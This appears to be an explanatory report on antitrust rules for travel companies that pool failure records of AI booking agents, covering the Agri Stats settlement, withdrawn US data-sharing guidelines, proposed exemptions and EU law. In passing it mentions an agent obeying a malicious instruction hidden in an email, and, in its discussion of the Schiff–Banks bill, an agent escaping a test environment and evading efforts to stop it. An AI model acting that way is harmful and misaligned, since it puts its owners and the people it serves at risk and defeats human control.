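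Such an agreement limits competition on cost, even though it can look like a sensible precaution. If all the companies agreed to keep an employee checking every change, C would lose a saving of about $1.90 on each of its roughly 5,000 changes a month. It could no longer use that saving, roughly $9,500 a month, to undercut companies with worse agents.

A safety argument may not make the agreement lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. A court might accept a narrow joint standard that improved the agent's work without suppressing competition, but companies would need legal advice before adopting one.

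Jointly refusing to buy from a developer is riskier still. Each travel company may decide on its own to stop using an agent it considers unsafe, but if the companies agree to drop it together, the developer could call this a group boycott. Courts condemn some boycotts without a full rule-of-reason analysis. Safety standards can also exclude a competitor. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters to keep plastic pipes out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them in 1988. A developer could misuse a pool in the same way if its allies wrote a standard that only its agent could meet.

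The operator should therefore supply evidence and leave decisions to each company. Agri Stats did much more than send out data. Its staff also advised several competing processors at once, and an executive at one of them summarized the advice as "Just raise your price." The operator shouldn't recommend a common autonomy limit, advise members on their fees or host discussions about which developer to punish. It can publish the formula that compares the cost of review with the cost of failures, and each company can enter its own figures privately.

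Individual advice from the operator can be a problem even if members never talk to each other. WSGR contrasts Agri Stats with RealPage, a company whose software recommended rents to landlords using their competitors' data. WSGR argues that the more a central body turns members' data into business decisions, the more a settlement is likely to restrict its work. Sending D an estimated failure rate of 1.6% is easier to defend than telling D to dismiss its reviewers and reduce its fee by $2.

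### The missing US guidelines

In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, described a safety zone for health care surveys. Until recently, companies in health care and other industries relied on it when exchanging data. An exchange qualified if it had at least five contributors, none supplied more than 25% of the data for any statistic, the data were at least three months old, and the published figures were aggregated. An exchange outside the zone could still be legal, but it didn't have the agencies' assurance that they wouldn't normally challenge it.

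In 2023, both agencies withdrew the statements containing that zone. In December 2024, they also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaborations among competitors. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, they said the guidelines were no longer reliable for modern markets.

In February 2026 the agencies began an inquiry into possible replacements. The FTC asked which new technologies and business models needed guidance, and gave information and data sharing as an example. DLA Piper (2026) gives April 24 as the deadline for comments. The agencies were still working on the guidelines on July 1, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). No draft or final version had appeared by early December.

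Several groups want clear limits again. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, asked the agencies to restore a safe harbour for collaborations whose members together have no more than 20% of the market, and to add one with a 25% limit for research and development. A small pool of travel companies could qualify, but a pool covering most of the industry, which would have better evidence, would be too large.

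### What the Agri Stats settlement allows

The best recent indication of the government's views is the settlement with Agri Stats that it and six states proposed on May 7, 2026. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* notes that a trial would have been the first federal enforcement trial in decades to focus on information exchange. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the exchange was illegal, and Agri Stats admitted nothing.

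On May 18 the court entered an order that makes Agri Stats follow the terms while the settlement awaits approval. The public had 60 days to comment after the government published the terms on June 5. By early December, no one had reported that the court had entered the final judgment. The judgment would last up to ten years and bind only Agri Stats and anyone who knowingly acts with the company. WSGR warns other companies not to treat the judgment as a revival of the 1996 safety zone.

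Agri Stats must stop selling its reports on meat prices. It may still report costs and output, but generally only as totals, averages or averages by quartile (a quarter of the contributors, grouped by results). It can't name contributors, rank them or say how many there are, though it may tell each one which quartile it is in.

The table compares the numerical limits with the old safety zone.

| Limit | 1996 safety zone | Agri Stats settlement |
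| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributors | At least five | At least three |
| Largest contributor's share of the data | 25% | 70% |
| Age of data | At least three months | 45 days on average, and 90 days after any production decision |

The settlement's limits on contributors apply only to reports that cover at least half of US sales in a segment, such as chicken. If a report that covers that much of the market gives quartile averages, it must also include at least three plants in each quartile, or at least 12 in total. A pool of five companies with one office each would have too few sites to meet the same rule.

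People disagree about whether these terms are strict enough. Justice Department officials said the settlement would help lower food prices. Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against monopolies, condemned the government for dropping the case. It points out that the participating processors made more than 90% of US chicken and turkey sales and 80% of pork sales. American Action Forum, a think tank, sees the case as a reason for the agencies to issue general guidance.

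### Testing an uneven pool

Suppose five travel companies contribute 10,000 runs, 72% from one company and 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% from the others. If the settlement's limits applied, the pool would have enough contributors, but the largest company's share would exceed the 70% limit. It would also exceed the old 25% limit.

The operator could fix this by using only a random sample of the large company's runs. To meet the 70% limit, it would cut that company's runs from 7,200 to 6,533. To meet the 25% limit, it would use 900 runs from each of the two largest companies and all the runs from the others. That leaves 3,600 runs, so the stricter limit seems to waste 64% of the evidence.

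Most of those runs add little to the estimate of the average, however, because runs from one company resemble each other. If κ, the strength of the pool's prior, is 200 and the operator weights the companies properly, the original 10,000 runs are worth about 810 independent runs and the remaining 3,600 are worth about 775. The stricter limit loses only about 4% of the information about the average. The operator would still need to examine all the runs for serious failures, since the discarded ones might include the only example.

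The stricter limit also protects the large company much better. Suppose the pool publishes a failure rate of 2%, and a competitor believes that the other four companies' combined rate is between 0.55% and 4.3%. If the large company has a 72% share, the competitor can infer that its rate is between about 1.1% and 2.6%. The range is almost the same at a 70% share, from 1.0% to 2.6%, but at 25% it widens to between zero and 6.4%. A new pool should therefore follow the old 25% limit where it can, even though a settlement with another company allows 70%.

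The operator has to repeat this test for every category it publishes. The pool might pass for bookings overall but fail for cruises because only two members sell them.

### Open access and old data

Restricting results to contributors discourages free riding, but it also resembles the "give-to-get" policy that the government criticized at Agri Stats. Processors received detailed information about their rivals, while the restaurants and grocery stores that bought their meat could not get this information at any price. A pool run for travel companies might similarly shut out airlines, customers and the agent's developer. The travel companies could then use what they alone knew about the agent's failure rate when negotiating with the developer.

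WSGR summarizes the settlement as giving everyone access without requiring data in return, but the settlement's text only stops Agri Stats from requiring outsiders to contribute. Agri Stats may still require meat processors to contribute before they buy reports. A pool following this model could likewise require travel companies to contribute before they buy the published results, while letting airlines and developers buy them without contributing.

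Even this would weaken the incentive to contribute in a pool that spans industries. Suppose 40 of the 100 companies in the earlier example were retailers and the other 60 were travel companies. Contributing still costs each company $2,000 a year, and each company's records are still worth $50 to every user. If all the retailers buy the results without contributing, each travel company gains only 60 × $50 − $2,000 = $1,000 a year instead of $3,000.

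The pool could try charging outsiders more than contributors. If contributors paid nothing, a retailer would prefer to contribute when outsiders had to pay more than $1,950 for access. But the settlement caps what Agri Stats can charge outsiders at the average price that small processors pay. If contributors and outsiders paid the same price, a retailer would save $2,000 by withholding its data and lose only the $50 that its own records are worth to it.

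An exception in the settlement allows Agri Stats to share some performance measures only with contributors, including animal deaths, rejected carcasses and energy use. The government explained that the evidence in the case did not indicate that this information could harm competition. An agent's failure rate is more like a mortality rate than a price, so the pool could reasonably argue for limiting detailed failure rates to contributors. That argument is untested, and the pool would be easier to defend if it published a basic report for everyone.

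Waiting 45 days can also make the data outdated. Under the settlement's schedule, data for February can't appear until April 1, when they are about 45 days old on average. A new version of an agent might be in use by then. The pool can give old runs less weight, but members still get warnings too late.

Suppose 100 companies each have 1,000 runs a month, and an update on February 1 raises the failure rate from 2% to 2.5%. At a single company, expected failures would rise from 20 to 25 a month, a difference that could easily be chance. Across the pool, they would rise from 2,000 to 2,500, which is a clear change when compared with the same companies' earlier results. If members learn of it only on April 1, the update will have caused about 1,000 extra failures, costing $60,000.

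Each company can see its own results at once, as the settlement allows. The operator could also publish failure rates sooner but delay run totals, which reveal more about output. It could send immediate warnings, such as "the new version mishandles vouchers", without any company's figures. Both measures depart from the settlement's schedule, so the operator should explain in writing why members need current information and why rivals can't use it to set prices.

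The settlement also bars Agri Stats from revealing how many companies contributed to a figure. Good statistical practice is to publish that number, but in small categories it can help a competitor work out who the contributors are. A pool's operator could instead publish an error range that already accounts for the number of companies, or say only that there are at least ten.

### Existing exemptions for cybersecurity and insurance

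The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows private companies to exchange information about cyber threats, and to help each other deal with them, without breaking antitrust law. If B's agent followed a malicious instruction hidden in an email, B could probably share the instruction and the method of attack under this law. The agent's wrong fares and refund errors would not count as cyber threats. The law also does not protect price fixing, boycotts or exchanges of prices or costs.

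Pillsbury notes that, even apart from that law, the agencies have suggested that properly designed exchanges of technical threat information are unlikely to be a problem. A pool may need to rely on that view because the 2015 law can lapse, as it did for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Congress then renewed it only temporarily, so a pool needs to check that it is in force.

A much older law, the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, generally exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but doesn't protect boycotts, coercion or intimidation. Congress removed most of this protection for health insurers in 2021. The exemption helps liability insurers combine loss records through rating bureaus, and might cover a similar pool of claims involving AI agents. It would not cover travel companies that share records to decide when to drop human review.

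### Which risks the Schiff–Banks bill covers

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a new exemption in U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would let companies exchange information about serious AI security risks. These include

- theft, copying or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in ways that threaten national security,
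- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons,
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system, and
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.

Vulnerabilities that allow unauthorized access also count if they create a substantial risk of these harms, or if the access benefits one of the four countries.

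Ordinary task failures, such as issuing a wrong refund, probably fall outside the bill because the agent's owner can still inspect it and switch it off. The bill would probably cover an agent that escapes from a test environment and evades attempts to stop it. It might also cover the email attack on B if the attack substantially reduced B's ability to control the agent, but a single cancelled flight probably wouldn't be enough.

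The companies would also have to exchange the information in good faith and exclusively to reduce a covered risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the activity serving another purpose. A pool also intended to save members $2 per review would have difficulty meeting that test. Companies receiving the information would need internal controls on its use, and the exemption would not cover exchanges of prices or costs.

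The exemption would be a defence in court, so it wouldn't stop anyone from suing. A company that relied on it would have to prove that it had more likely than not met the conditions. D would therefore need records of why it shared each type of information and what it did with the answers.

The bill would separately allow agreements to delay or limit AI development, release or use, again only to reduce the covered risks. Companies would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the risk and the proposed limit. A joint ban on agents that could disable an airline might qualify, but an agreement to keep employees checking every refund almost certainly wouldn't. Even for a covered risk, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies by showing that their actions would probably increase such risks overall.

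### Exemption, guidance or neither

The argument for an exemption is that companies may avoid useful cooperation that could lead to years of litigation and triple damages. They may be especially cautious about agreements to slow AI development, since a court could see them as competitors agreeing to produce less. In autumn 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

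Judging by the headline, the administration objected that such an exemption could protect the largest companies from competition. A month earlier, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). A company can consistently want both, because it might accept a slowdown only if its rivals had to slow down too. But the companies asking for the exemption could also profit from it, which is a good reason to define it narrowly.

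Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official, by contrast, wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were asked about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities, which are much riskier than sharing failure counts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. A few thought existing law was enough, and one of them suggested regulating AI developers directly instead. At least one was open to a formal exemption.

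Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves AI companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. One existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits damages to actual losses for qualifying joint ventures that notify the antitrust agencies. A pool might qualify if its work counts as joint research, but the limit wouldn't cover sharing prices or costs that the research doesn't need.

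For a pool of ordinary agent failures, guidance would be more useful than an exemption, because members need to know how much detail they can share and how soon, not permission to fix prices, limit output or boycott anyone. Until the agencies publish new guidelines, the operator can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The operator should ask before collecting any records. The department might take months to answer, and a favourable letter wouldn't prevent private lawsuits.

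### Information exchange in the European Union

A pool with European members also has to follow Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and coordinated behaviour that restrict competition. Some exchanges, such as competitors telling each other their future prices, are serious enough that the authorities don't need to prove any effect on the market. For other exchanges, they examine what the information reveals, how old and detailed it is, who can see it and how concentrated the market is. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines explain this approach and set no general age at which data become safe, so the pool can't rely on waiting 45 days or three months.

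A company can break antitrust law just by receiving information. EU courts presume that a company takes account of what it has learned about its competitors' plans if it stays in the market. If B emailed D its future change fees, D couldn't just ignore the message, and should clearly reject the information and report it to its lawyers. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

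Companies can defend an information exchange that restricts competition if it improves products or efficiency, gives customers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. Members of a pool could argue that it reduces booking errors and unnecessary reviews, but they would find it harder to explain why they needed each other's individual run counts to achieve this.

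The EU once had a specific antitrust exemption for insurers that jointly compiled loss statistics. The Commission let it expire in 2017, so insurers now have to assess these exchanges of data under the general rules.

The closest European precedent for an agent pool may be *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), in which the Court of Justice considered a Spanish register that lenders used to share information about customers' debts and missed payments. Like a pool of failure records, the register helped companies judge a risk that their own records couldn't fully show. The court said that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify each other and the terms of access don't discriminate between them. The lenders also had to decide for themselves whether to make each loan.
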